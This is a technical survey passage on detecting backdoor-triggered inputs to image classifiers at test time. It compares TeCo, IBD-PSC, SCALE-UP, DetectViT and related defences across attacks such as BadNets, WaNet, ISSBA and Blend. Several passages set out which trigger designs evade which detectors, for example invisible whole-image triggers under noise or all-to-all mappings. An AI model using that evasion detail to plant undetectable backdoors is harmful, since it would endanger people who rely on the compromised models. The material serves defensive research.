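TeCo averages 0.943 overall, against 0.852 for Frequency. Much of that gap comes from WaNet, where Frequency scores between 0.43 and 0.66 while TeCo never drops below 0.88. On the input-aware attack, Frequency is better in nine of the ten settings, often with a perfect score. TeCo's advantage is that it rarely fails badly, and it uses only hard labels.

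The exception is BadNets on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT-xs, which Liu and colleagues do not explain. The attack worked, with a success rate of 95.7%. Even at the best threshold, TeCo flagged 44% of clean pictures and missed 10% of triggered ones. For the other six attacks on the same dataset and architecture, the false positive rate at the best threshold was between 7% and 22%. This patch may have reacted more evenly to the corruptions than most triggers do, which would place it near the blind spot. The clean pictures may also have reacted less evenly in this model, and the AUROC cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

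Liu and colleagues also varied the attack. On ImageNet200 with Swin-Base, a trigger patch of 7 by 7 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, gave an AUROC of 0.996, slightly above the 0.978 for a 21 by 21 patch. Detection was weaker for all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves each class to a different wrong class (class 1 to class 4, say) instead of sending every image to one target class. On GTSRB, the average AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.775.

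When Liu and colleagues took a threshold from a backdoored GTSRB model and applied it to a model without a backdoor, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. So clean images do not react evenly to corruption in every model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defender could feed in a batch of clean images and treat a high false positive rate as a sign that the model has no backdoor.

### Which corruptions carry the signal

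The supplement to the paper breaks the result down by group of corruptions, averaged over all attacks, datasets and architectures.

| Corruptions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.780 |
| Blur only | 0.661 |
| Nature only | 0.637 |
| Digital only | 0.536 |
| Noise and blur | 0.906 |
| Noise and nature | 0.907 |
| Noise and digital | 0.900 |
| Blur and nature | 0.756 |
| Blur and digital | 0.734 |
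| Nature and digital | 0.708 |
| All fifteen | 0.945 |

More kinds of corruption give better detection, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but noise matters far more than the others. Any pair that includes noise reaches an AUROC of at least 0.90, while pairs without it reach at most 0.76. The supplement also has four columns that appear to show the results of leaving out one group at a time. If so, dropping noise cuts the AUROC to 0.771, while dropping any other group leaves it at 0.92 or above. So TeCo mostly measures the difference between how the predicted label reacts to noise and how it reacts to the other corruptions.

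The results for different spread measures fit this reading. The standard deviation scores 0.944 and the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean) scores 0.945. The range, which uses only the largest and smallest of the fifteen numbers, scores 0.912, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) scores 0.895. The quartile deviation scores only 0.708. It is half the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, so it ignores the most extreme values at both ends.

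A triggered picture might lose its label at severity 1 under the three types of noise and keep it under the other twelve corruption types. The standard deviation of its fifteen numbers is then 2, but their quartile deviation is 0, because the three outliers lie outside the quartiles. The sharp drop suggests that many triggered pictures behave roughly like this, with a few corruption types giving different results from the rest. Liu and colleagues offer only an untested hypothesis, about texture and structure, for why noise should affect triggers differently.

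The severity levels matter less to TeCo's performance than the types of corruption. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the maximum severity set to each value from 1 to 5. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the average AUROC over the five settings was 0.918, and the standard deviation rounded to zero. With a maximum of 1, TeCo records only whether the predicted label stays the same under the mildest version of each corruption, which was evidently enough on this model. Results varied more on CIFAR-100, where the average was 0.884, compared with 0.920 for the full range of severities.

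### Choosing the threshold without clean pictures

Liu and colleagues also tested TeCo with a fixed threshold of 1 for every attack, dataset and model, so that it would not need clean images. About half of the test images carried a trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. TeCo's accuracy was 0.792 on the convolutional networks and 0.787 on the transformers.

| Threshold of 1 | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet200 |
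|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 0.852 | 0.924 | 0.774 | 0.650 | 0.761 |
| Transformers | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.778 | 0.757 | 0.761 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC with PreActResNet18 is 0.969, but the fixed threshold of 1 classifies only 65% of pictures correctly. The score separates clean pictures from triggered ones, so the low accuracy comes from the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 raises accuracy to 79.3% on the same models but is clearly worse than 1 on GTSRB, so no single value suits every dataset.

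Clean pictures can easily score above 1. For example, a clean picture scores 1.02 if its label first changes at severity 3 under thirteen corruption types and never changes under the other two. It is not unusual for the label to stay the same under two types, because mild brightening and light compression often leave a picture recognisable.

Liu and colleagues also let the defender estimate the threshold as the average score of a few clean images. They report an average accuracy of 0.899 on convolutional networks with one clean image and 0.905 with fifty. The one-image figure is hard to believe. Barring ties, a random clean image scores above another half of the time, so a threshold taken from one clean image should flag about half of the clean images on average, which would cap the accuracy near 0.75. Ties could explain the figure if most clean images scored exactly 0, but then a fixed threshold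 of 0 would do just as well, and it reached only 0.697. On Tiny ImageNet, the reported accuracy is also identical to four decimals for 1, 10 and 50 clean images. Either the draws were lucky or the procedure differed from the printed formula.

A more believable test was to tune the threshold on one attack and apply it to the others. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the best threshold for BadNets gave an average accuracy of 0.897 on the other six attacks. It missed 5% of triggered images and flagged 15% of clean ones.

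### A later test on vision transformers

In the original experiments, TeCo did at least as well on transformers as on convolutional networks on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results in *DetectViT*, where they used TeCo as a baseline for their own detector, which uses the attention inside a transformer.

| Attack | Model | TeCo AUROC | SCALE-UP AUROC |
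|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| BadEncoder | ViT-T | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| DRUPE | ViT-T | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Low-frequency | ViT-S | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Label-consistent | ViT-S | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Blend with an optimised pattern | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

BadViT and TrojViT are designed for transformers, and BadCLIP targets CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. BadEncoder and DRUPE plant the backdoor in a network that learns from unlabelled pictures. Liu and colleagues tested none of these five attacks, so a drop in detection performance on them would not contradict the earlier results.

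The low-frequency attack is harder to dismiss. Both groups ran it on Tiny ImageNet with attack settings from BackdoorBench, an open-source collection. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.982 with MobileViT-xs, and Huang and colleagues report 0.52 with ViT-S. MobileViT-xs mixes convolutions with attention, whereas ViT-S is a plain transformer, so the architecture may account for some of the gap. Both groups also had their own detector to promote.

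SCALE-UP reached 0.95 on the same low-frequency attack and 0.91 on the optimised Blend pattern, where TeCo was at or below chance. One would expect this if the triggers held the label under almost any change, but brightening is only one such change, and Huang and colleagues did not record the severities at which each label failed. At the threshold they used for the low-frequency attack, TeCo caught 99.6% of triggered pictures but also flagged 62.4% of clean ones, so the clean pictures also reacted unevenly on this model.

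## How does IBD-PSC test an input by enlarging the model's parameters?

SCALE-UP and TeCo change the picture, while IBD-PSC changes the model. Hou and colleagues wanted to avoid SCALE-UP's clipping of pixel values at 255, which can hide a white trigger. The model's parameters also affect its prediction, and they have no upper limit. IBD-PSC therefore multiplies some parameters by 1.5 and gives the model the original picture, so the trigger reaches the first layer intact.

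The parameters it enlarges belong to a component called batch normalisation.

### What happens inside an enlarged layer

Convolutional networks usually apply batch normalisation after each convolution. It keeps the numbers that pass through the network in a steady range, which makes training easier. For a value $a$ in one channel (the responses to one learned feature), it computes

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

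Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are parameters that the network learns. IBD-PSC multiplies both by a factor $\omega = 1.5$, so the layer's output grows by the same factor:

$$\omega\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\omega\beta = \omega b$$

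The next normalisation layer does not undo this when the model is in use, because it relies on averages that it stored during training, and these still describe the smaller values. During training it would undo it, because it computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of pictures, and both would also be 1.5 times as large. The two modes can give very different results. *Analyzing the Training Dynamics of Image Restoration Transformers* (2025) reports that a network with batch normalisation worked well in training mode and much worse in evaluation mode.

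Suppose a layer has $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and receives the value 3. Its output is 1.2 × 2 + 0.4 = 2.8. Multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 raises the output to 1.8 × 2 + 0.6 = 4.2, which is also 1.5 times as large. Suppose the next normalisation layer receives this output directly and has a stored mean of 2, a stored standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. Its output rises from 0.8 to 2.2. With freshly computed statistics (a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5), it would have stayed at 0.8.

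Some features that were off also switch on. In the same layer, an input of 1.5 gave −0.5 before, which the usual activation function sets to zero. The enlarged input is 2.25 and gives 0.25, so the feature now influences the layers that follow. Enlarging several layers in a row compounds these changes. The effect is much smaller if only the last layer is enlarged. In a network without skip connections, this multiplies the features behind all the class scores by the same factor, which mostly leaves the label unchanged and makes the model more confident.

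### How the confidence reacts

Hou and colleagues tried this on four ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, each with twenty batch-normalisation layers. One model had no backdoor, and the other three had a BadNets, a WaNet and a BATT backdoor respectively, each with a poisoning rate of 10%. They enlarged the last of these layers, then the last two, and so on until they had enlarged all twenty, and each time measured the average confidence in the original label over 2,000 test images.

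In the backdoored models, this confidence fell for clean images as more layers were enlarged, but barely changed for triggered ones. The paper calls this parameter-oriented scaling consistency (PSC). The model without a backdoor showed no such difference. A later attack paper, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), found the stable predictions only when the backdoor had a single target class.

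Hou and colleagues also give a theorem that enlarging one layer's parameters enough sends every input to the target class. In practice, the factor needed for a single layer varied widely and was sometimes huge, so they applied a small factor to many layers instead.

### From the observation to a score

The defender first prepares the altered models, which takes 100 clean pictures with known labels:

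1. Multiply the scale and shift of the last batch-normalisation layer by 1.5 and measure the error rate on the clean pictures.
2. Do the same with the last two layers, the last three, and so on.
3. Stop at the first number of layers, $k$, for which the error rate exceeds 60%.
4. Build five models, with the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers enlarged.

The search is for the point where the model's accuracy on clean pictures starts to collapse. Up to 40% of clean pictures may still get the right label at that point, so a single altered model would be a poor test.

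For each incoming picture, the defender then records the label the original model predicts and averages the five altered models' confidence in that label. If the average exceeds 0.9, the defender flags the picture.

Suppose a backdoored CIFAR-10 model has "truck" as its target class and the search stops at $k = 10$, as it did for an ordinary backdoored model in the paper's experiments. The confidences in this example are invented.

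| Model | Clean ship: confidence in "ship" | Triggered frog: confidence in "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Last 10 layers enlarged | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Last 11 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Last 12 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Last 13 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Last 14 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| PSC (average of the five altered models) | 0.23 | 0.988 |

The defender accepts the ship and flags the frog. The defender flags an input only if its five confidences fall short of 1 by less than 0.5 in total. A triggered picture with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65 has a PSC of 0.884, so it is accepted.

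The score's formula contains a slip in the paper. It reads

$$\mathrm{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k+n-1} \hat F_i^{\omega}(x)_{y'}$$

where $n$ is the number of altered models, $\hat F_i^{\omega}$ is the model with its last $i$ layers enlarged, and the subscript $y'$ picks out the confidence in the original label. The sum should start at $i = k$, as the paper's description of the models makes clear. As printed, the formula would add 14 confidences in this example and divide by 5. The first nine models have fewer enlarged layers and would mostly still recognise the ship, so the clean picture would easily pass 0.9 and the defender would flag it.

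The published search also has no rule for a model that stays accurate until nearly all its layers are enlarged. With twenty layers, $k$ can be at most 16 if the defender wants five different models.

### What the original experiments found

Hou and colleagues used the same factor, number of altered models, error limit and threshold for every attack and dataset. The table gives AUROC, then F1, for ResNet-18. The third dataset is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

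| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 / 0.967 | 0.968 / 0.965 | 1.000 / 0.992 |
| Blend | 0.998 / 0.960 | 0.953 / 0.928 | 0.989 / 0.833 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.972 / 0.942 | 0.940 / 0.946 | 0.994 / 0.988 |
| Input-aware | 0.983 / 0.952 | 0.970 / 0.971 | 0.994 / 0.996 |
| WaNet | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.986 / 0.973 | 0.967 / 0.981 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 / 0.986 | 0.972 / 0.971 | 0.989 / 0.987 |
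| BATT | 0.999 / 0.966 | 0.969 / 0.968 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
| Average, as printed | 0.992 / 0.961 | 0.969 / 0.962 | 0.990 / 0.974 |

These results are strong, even for F1, which uses a fixed threshold. But that threshold suits some attacks less well. Against Blend on the ImageNet subset, the score ranks pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but F1 is only 0.833.

IBD-PSC's seven AUROC scores average 0.991, 0.965 and 0.990, close to the printed averages. The printed average for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 is 0.731, but its seven scores in the same table average 0.874, so IBD-PSC leads there by about 0.12, not 0.26.

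The models were also more realistic than those in the SCALE-UP experiments. Hou and colleagues trained with random flips, crops or rotations, and their backdoored models correctly classified 70% to 82% of clean pictures in the ImageNet subset, compared with 37% for the weakest Tiny ImageNet models in the SCALE-UP paper. IBD-PSC thus did well on models whose clean predictions were fairly reliable.

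IBD-PSC averaged an AUROC of 0.978 against six more attacks on CIFAR-10, including the subnet replacement attack (0.976), the source-specific TaCT (0.986) and Adap-Patch (0.999). Its lowest score was 0.939, against NARCISSUS, which leaves all training labels correct. Against the label-consistent attack, the AUROC was 0.980 but F1 was only 0.834, so 0.9 was again a poor threshold.

Lower poisoning rates weakened detection only a little. At 0.5% on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.955 for BadNets, 0.913 for BATT and 0.936 for WaNet. The WaNet backdoor had barely formed at that rate, with an attack success rate of 3.9%, and its AUROC covers only the triggered pictures that the model assigned to the target class. The paper also reports that IBD-PSC caught 79.1% of triggered pictures and flagged 86.4% of clean ones in the WaNet test. A detector with those rates can reach an AUROC of at most 0.82, which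 contradicts the reported 0.936. The false positive rate may be a misprint for 8.64%.

IBD-PSC did less well in a later test by other researchers, though its results were still favourable when the classes were balanced. *RPP* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned samples in datasets whose classes differ in size, tested IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP against ten attacks. At the lowest setting of its imbalance parameter, IBD-PSC caught 91% of triggered pictures on average and flagged 10% of clean ones, compared with 79% and 21% for SCALE-UP. IBD-PSC's averages worsened to 79% and 19% at a setting of 10, and to 43% and 24% at 200. Hou and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset with equally sized classes, so those experiments could not reveal this weakness.

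### How much the settings matter

On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues tested scaling factors from 1 to 2 against the BadNets, WaNet and BATT attacks. AUROC and F1 rose quickly at first and levelled off close to 1 once the factor reached about 1.5. Factors below 1, which shrink the parameters, made detection worse, and F1 fell towards zero.

The choice of which layers to enlarge matters much more. Enlarging layers from the first one forwards still detected most attacks but did poorly against Blend, BATT and the label-consistent attack. Hou and colleagues suggest that these triggers look much like ordinary image features in the early layers.

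Enlarging all twenty layers caused failures. The AUROC dropped to 0.664 for Blend, 0.679 for Adap-Patch and 0.224 for the label-consistent attack, with F1 scores of 0.060, 0 and 0. (The text lists WaNet among the failures, but its AUROC in the table is 0.938.) An F1 of 0 means that no triggered picture scored above 0.9, so the enlargement had disturbed the triggered predictions as well. The method therefore has to enlarge enough layers to disturb clean predictions, but few enough to leave triggered ones intact. The search for $k$ uses only clean pictures, so the defender can tell when enough layers are enlarged but not when too many are.

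**The remaining settings.** Most of these had little effect:

- Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 gave a high F1 against all three attacks.
- Error limits from 10% to 90% made little difference for BadNets and WaNet. For BATT, F1 fluctuated and was higher at about 60%.
- More altered models helped against WaNet and BATT until there were five, and made no difference for BadNets.
- With each CIFAR-10 class as the target in turn, the average AUROC for every attack stayed above 0.96.

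Hou and colleagues mention that as few as 25 clean images can be enough. This held for most of the six attacks they tried, but F1 on the subnet replacement attack kept rising up to 100 images. Since a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, 100 is safer.

### Confidence or labels

In IBD-PSC, unlike in SCALE-UP, the defender can read the model's predicted probabilities. To test whether this helps, Hou and colleagues built a version of IBD-PSC that counts unchanged labels instead of averaging confidences. The table gives the false positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 images outside the target class.

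| Attack | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC with labels | IBD-PSC with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 29.0% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 19.8% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| PhysicalBA | 24.0% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 28.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 20.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 18.8% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 29.3% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 25.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Average | 24.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Most of the improvement over SCALE-UP is already there when IBD-PSC counts labels, so it comes from the change to the model and not from the finer score. (Clean pictures of the target class are a harder case, and for WaNet the confidence version flagged 69% of them.)

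The further drop from labels to confidence follows from arithmetic. If one of the five models changes its label, its confidence in the original label is at most 0.5, because another class scores at least as high. The average is then at most (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9, which is not above the threshold. Any picture that the confidence version flags must therefore keep its label in all five models, so the label version flags it too at the same threshold. This means the confidence version never flags more pictures than the label version, whether clean or triggered. The comparison reports no detection rates for the label version, so it does not show how many triggered pictures the stricter rule misses. The high F1 scores for the full method suggest that the number is usually small.

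### What the defender needs

IBD-PSC needs white-box access, so a customer who sends pictures to someone else's service cannot run it, although the service could. The method requires no training, and the defender can store just one copy of the model and derive the five enlarged versions from it.

The method also needs the clean, labelled pictures for the layer search, and it needs a network with batch normalisation. Hou and colleagues justify using this type of layer by saying that almost all advanced networks have it. They also tested the method on PreActResNet18 and MobileNet, with AUROC values between 0.937 and 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but both architectures are convolutional and use batch normalisation too.

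Vision transformers typically use layer normalisation. *MVFormer* (2024), which combines several kinds of normalisation in one vision model, compares the formulas. Batch normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation of a channel across all positions and all pictures in the batch, while layer normalisation takes them across the channels at a single position. Layer normalisation therefore computes fresh statistics for every input and needs no stored averages. *SLaNC* (2024) describes the operation as setting a vector to length one and then multiplying each of its entries by a learned factor. If an earlier layer makes the whole vector 1.5 times as long, the first step cancels the increase.

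The cancellation is not complete. A transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, so enlarging only the output changes their relative size. Enlarging the scale and shift just before an attention layer also sharpens the attention, because the attention weights depend on products of two enlarged quantities. A version of IBD-PSC for transformers is therefore conceivable, but it would need its own experiments, and a factor of 1.5 on the last few layers might have too little effect or the wrong one.

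Detectors from 2026 for attention-based models use other methods. DetectViT, by Huang and colleagues, needs access to the model's internals, as IBD-PSC does, but does not modify the model. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which weighs the parts of the picture differently. Huang and colleagues observed that a conspicuous patch draws nearly all heads to the same spot, while a faint overlay makes some heads concentrate much more narrowly than others. DetectViT computes one score for each effect and flags a picture if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on 64 to 128 clean pictures, which can come from an unrelated dataset. Against BadCLIP, it caught every triggered picture and flagged 0.17% of clean ones. It needs no altered copies, because it uses attention weights that the model already computes.

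*BackdoorIDS* (2026), a detector for pretrained vision encoders, returns to altering the image. It masks more and more of the image, records how the encoder's output changes, and flags the image if the outputs fall into more than one cluster. It needs no clean images. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) is the closest of these works to IBD-PSC. It multiplies attention inside text-to-image generators by factors between 0.2 and 20 and compares the responses with those to 1,000 clean samples. It uses both shrinking and enlarging, whereas shrinking the parameters weakened IBD-PSC.

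## Are triggered inputs sturdier or more fragile than clean ones?

Triggered inputs can be sturdier than clean ones under one kind of change and more fragile under another, even when the trigger is the same. SCALE-UP brightens the pixels and IBD-PSC enlarges the model's parameters, and both work because these changes alter predictions on triggered inputs less than predictions on clean ones. ShrinkPad, an older defence, works because a small shift or change of size disables many triggers but barely affects predictions on clean inputs.

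### One patch, opposite reactions

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set with a 3-by-3 black-and-grey square, always in the same place. The attack success rate was 100% on both VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images cut this to below 50%.

Darkening the square's grey pixels made the success rate drop sharply, while brightening them made no difference. SCALE-UP started from this result, which also appears in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the paper. The success rate was already 100%, so this experiment could not have shown that brightening strengthens a trigger.

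A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is has to change the whole picture. Li and colleagues tried mirroring, noise, colour changes and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and places it at random within a black border. The table gives their results for BadNets on ResNet-34, with a black-and-white square as the trigger. The noise levels are standard deviations on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

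| Change to the test picture | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 100% |
| Mirrored left to right | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded | 91.4% | 1.5% |
| Brightness changed by up to 40% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Noise of 5 | 91.2% | 100% |
| Noise of 10 | 79.8% | 100% |
| Noise of 20 | 36.4% | 100% |

Mirroring makes the triggered pictures fragile and noise makes them sturdy. The colour change is useless to a detector because hardly any prediction reacts.

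Li and colleagues wanted to disable the trigger, so they judged noise a failure and recommended spatial changes such as mirroring. Noise is useful for detection, however, because it destroys the object and leaves the trigger working. An input is suspicious if its label changes after mirroring or stays the same after noise.

The accuracies also bound each rule's false alarm rate. If mirroring changes a clean picture's label, at least one of the two predictions was wrong, so this can happen to at most 5.9% + 6.4% = 12.3% of clean pictures. Under noise of 20, at least 94.1% + 36.4% − 100% = 30.5% of clean pictures must be classified correctly both with and without the noise, so they keep their label and would raise a false alarm. A detector that uses noise therefore needs several noise levels or stronger noise.

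Mirroring did not reduce the success rate of the label-consistent attack, whose trigger is symmetrical. On ResNet-34, the rate was 98.7% before and 98.8% after. ShrinkPad with four pixels cut it to 4.8%, but with two pixels left it at 24.2% on ResNet-34 and 67.1% on VGG-19. Triggers that cover the whole picture can be fragile too. When the trigger was a faint perturbation over all pixels, computed to mislead a clean model, four-pixel shrinking cut the success rate from 100% to 6.2% on ResNet-34 and 12.4% on VGG-19.

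### How far the features move

A classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a class from them. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, measured fragility in these features rather than in the label:

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(\tau(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature list of picture $x$, and $\tau$ is a transformation, which in the main experiments is a random rotation followed by a shift. A large $\Delta$ means the transformation changed the features a lot.

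Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models under eight attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. Before the transformation, triggered pictures of different objects lay close together in feature space. After it, they lay near the clean pictures of their true classes. Clean pictures moved too, but much less. They then ranked the training pictures by $\Delta$, treated the top 5% as poisoned and the bottom 20% as clean, and reported that both groups were nearly 100% pure in most cases. When they made backdoored CIFAR-10 models unlearn the first group and relearn the second, the average attack success rate over seven attacks fell from 97.3% to 0.3%, and accuracy stayed at 92.4%.

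Li and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. They mapped which pixels mattered most to the prediction. In a triggered picture these lay mainly on the patch, but after the picture was shrunk and padded they lay mainly on the object. So when the trigger is broken, the model goes back to classifying the object, and the label changes because the object is not of the target class.

$\Delta$ therefore measures how far a picture's features move once the trigger stops working, not how easily the trigger breaks. In clean-label attacks, the attacker poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, so the object and the trigger both point to that class. The features then move little when the trigger fails, and the plain score did not separate poisoned training pictures from clean ones. Chen and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to push its classes apart before the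 score worked.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fragility of triggered pictures to the model overfitting the trigger, and Guo and colleagues attribute their sturdiness under brightening to the same overfitting. So knowing that a model has overfitted is not enough to predict how a triggered picture will react. Both findings may be explained by an overfitted model responding very strongly to one narrow pattern. The prediction would then survive any change that leaves the pattern recognisable, however badly it damages the rest of the picture, while a change to the pattern itself would remove the effect abruptly.

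### Noise in place of brightening

Guo and colleagues tested most directly whether the type of perturbation matters. They kept SCALE-UP's score but made the copies by adding increasing amounts of random noise instead of brightening the image. The table gives the AUROC of the version that needs no clean images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, brightening | CIFAR-10, noise | Tiny ImageNet, brightening | Tiny ImageNet, noise |
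|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.816 | 0.904 | 0.711 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.763 | 0.632 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.497 | 0.943 | 0.531 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.421 | 0.948 | 0.467 |
| Average, as printed | 0.928 | 0.724 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The six noise scores on Tiny ImageNet average 0.699. Noise works about as well as brightening against BadNets and PhysicalBA, whose triggers are visible patches, and slightly better in two of the four comparisons. Against WaNet and ISSBA it is no better than guessing. The score of 0.421 for ISSBA on CIFAR-10 means that triggered pictures were more fragile than clean ones, keeping their labels less often.

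The class correction did not help. With it, the CIFAR-10 average was 0.729, and WaNet fell further, to 0.432.

Guo and colleagues suspect that invisible triggers covering the whole picture produce less robust features, but they say they have no theory for it. They do not give the noise levels in their experiment, although noise level made a large difference in Li and colleagues' results. They probably also ran the experiment on the models they had trained to react to noise as a clean model would, so an ordinary WaNet or ISSBA model might give a different result.

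### Trigger by trigger

The size and contrast of each trigger explain much of the pattern. The explanation below is partly inference, because no single study tested every perturbation on every trigger.

A black-and-white patch has a contrast of 255 levels, nearly 13 times the standard deviation of the strongest noise in the first table, so it stays legible when the object no longer is. Brightening also damages the object more than the patch, unless clipping hides the patch. A shift disrupts the patch more, because a ship moved by three pixels still looks like a ship, but the model was trained with the patch in only one place. Shrinking also blurs the patch. When a 32-pixel picture shrinks to 28 pixels, a 3-pixel square becomes about 2.6 pixels wide, and its edges mix with the background.

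**Blended image.** If an attacker mixes a cartoon into a CIFAR-10 picture at 20% strength, the overlay has a contrast of at most 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels but covers all 1,024 pixels. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel and partly cancels when the network combines evidence over a large area, so a coarse overlay should withstand it well. Li and colleagues tested a much smaller overlay, a 3-by-3 square at 20% strength, and it still had a success rate of 99.5% under noise of 20. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a method for training clean models on poisoned data, found that most BadNets and Blend pictures also kept their predictions under perturbations computed to change them. Brightening multiplies the overlay and the object by the same factor, so the overlay's share of the picture stays the same until clipping starts. Rotation does break the overlay, as Chen and colleagues' results on two Blend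 attacks show.

WaNet's trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture. Brightening does not move edges, so the warp survives wherever clipping has not erased them. Noise obscures the exact positions of edges, which is where the warp shows. Shrinking and padding resample the picture, which could also disturb the warp, but ShrinkPad performed close to chance against WaNet. Guo and colleagues did not record whether the warp survived or whether predictions on clean pictures changed as often as those on triggered ones.

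If ISSBA's steganographic pattern changes a pixel by 4 levels, for example, multiplying the pixel values by 5 raises the change to 20 levels, and the pattern keeps its strength relative to the object. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 is five times as strong as the original pattern and can hide it. The model then classifies the picture by its object, and the label changes. A clean picture under the same noise may still show its object clearly enough to keep its label, which would explain why triggered pictures were the less stable group.

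### Training determines what a trigger survives

The same patch can be fragile or sturdy depending on how the model learned it. Li and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack but randomly mirrored, shrank and padded the training pictures, shrinking them by at most four pixels. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time when the defender mirrored pictures or shrank them by two or four pixels. Its success rate fell dramatically only when the defender shrank them by more than four. Li and colleagues also printed CIFAR-10 pictures carrying the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on transformed pictures assigned every photograph to the target class, while the ordinary backdoored model recognised the objects.

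PhysicalBA is this kind of attack, which may explain why ShrinkPad detected it much less well than ordinary BadNets in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Noise and brightening detected both.

Ordinary training might have a similar effect without any effort from the attacker. Li and colleagues stamped the patch after randomly cropping the training pictures, so its position never changed. If an attacker publishes poisoned pictures and the victim then crops and mirrors them at random, as most training does, the model sees the patch in many positions. The drop below 50% after a shift of two or three pixels may therefore overstate how fragile patches are in practice.

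Position still matters for physical triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects that people wear or hold as triggers for face recognition. It found that their location was critical, because the models respond more to features near the centre of the face than at its edge. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on attacking traffic-sign recognition, describes early digital triggers as highly vulnerable to environmental factors.

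### What a useful perturbation has to do

A perturbation helps a detector only if it changes the predicted labels of either clean or triggered inputs and leaves those of the other group mostly unchanged. It can fail because it is too weak, like the colour changes, or because it disturbs both groups equally. The defender must also know which group should change. In these experiments, brightening works for the widest range of triggers because it damages objects while keeping the position and relative strength of most triggers. Shifts work for fixed patches if the model did not see the patches move during training.

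Other work has also found that the perturbation has to match the trigger. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* found that training on pictures deliberately altered with common perturbations protects against only certain trigger patterns. In *Don't FREAK Out*, Al Kader Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023) found that models are sensitive to different spatial frequencies, from coarse shapes to fine texture, on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. Their detector worked against attacks that hide the trigger in the frequency spectrum, but against only some of the others.

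TeCo does not need to assume that triggered inputs are sturdier or more fragile, because its score is the spread, across corruptions, of the severities at which the label changes. Under noise, an input with a patch trigger should keep its label up to the highest severity, while one with an ISSBA pattern should lose it early. Under brightening, the ISSBA input should keep its label. The two triggers respond to noise in opposite ways, but both get a high score as long as some other corruption gives a different result. This may be why noise contributed so much to detection when Liu and colleagues compared groups of corruptions.

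However, TeCo makes little use of the evidence on shifts. Its fifteen corruptions include elastic distortion and zoom blur, but not mirroring or a plain shift. Adding a mild shift might help it detect fixed patches such as those in BadNets, the attack on which it did worst in the original experiments, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

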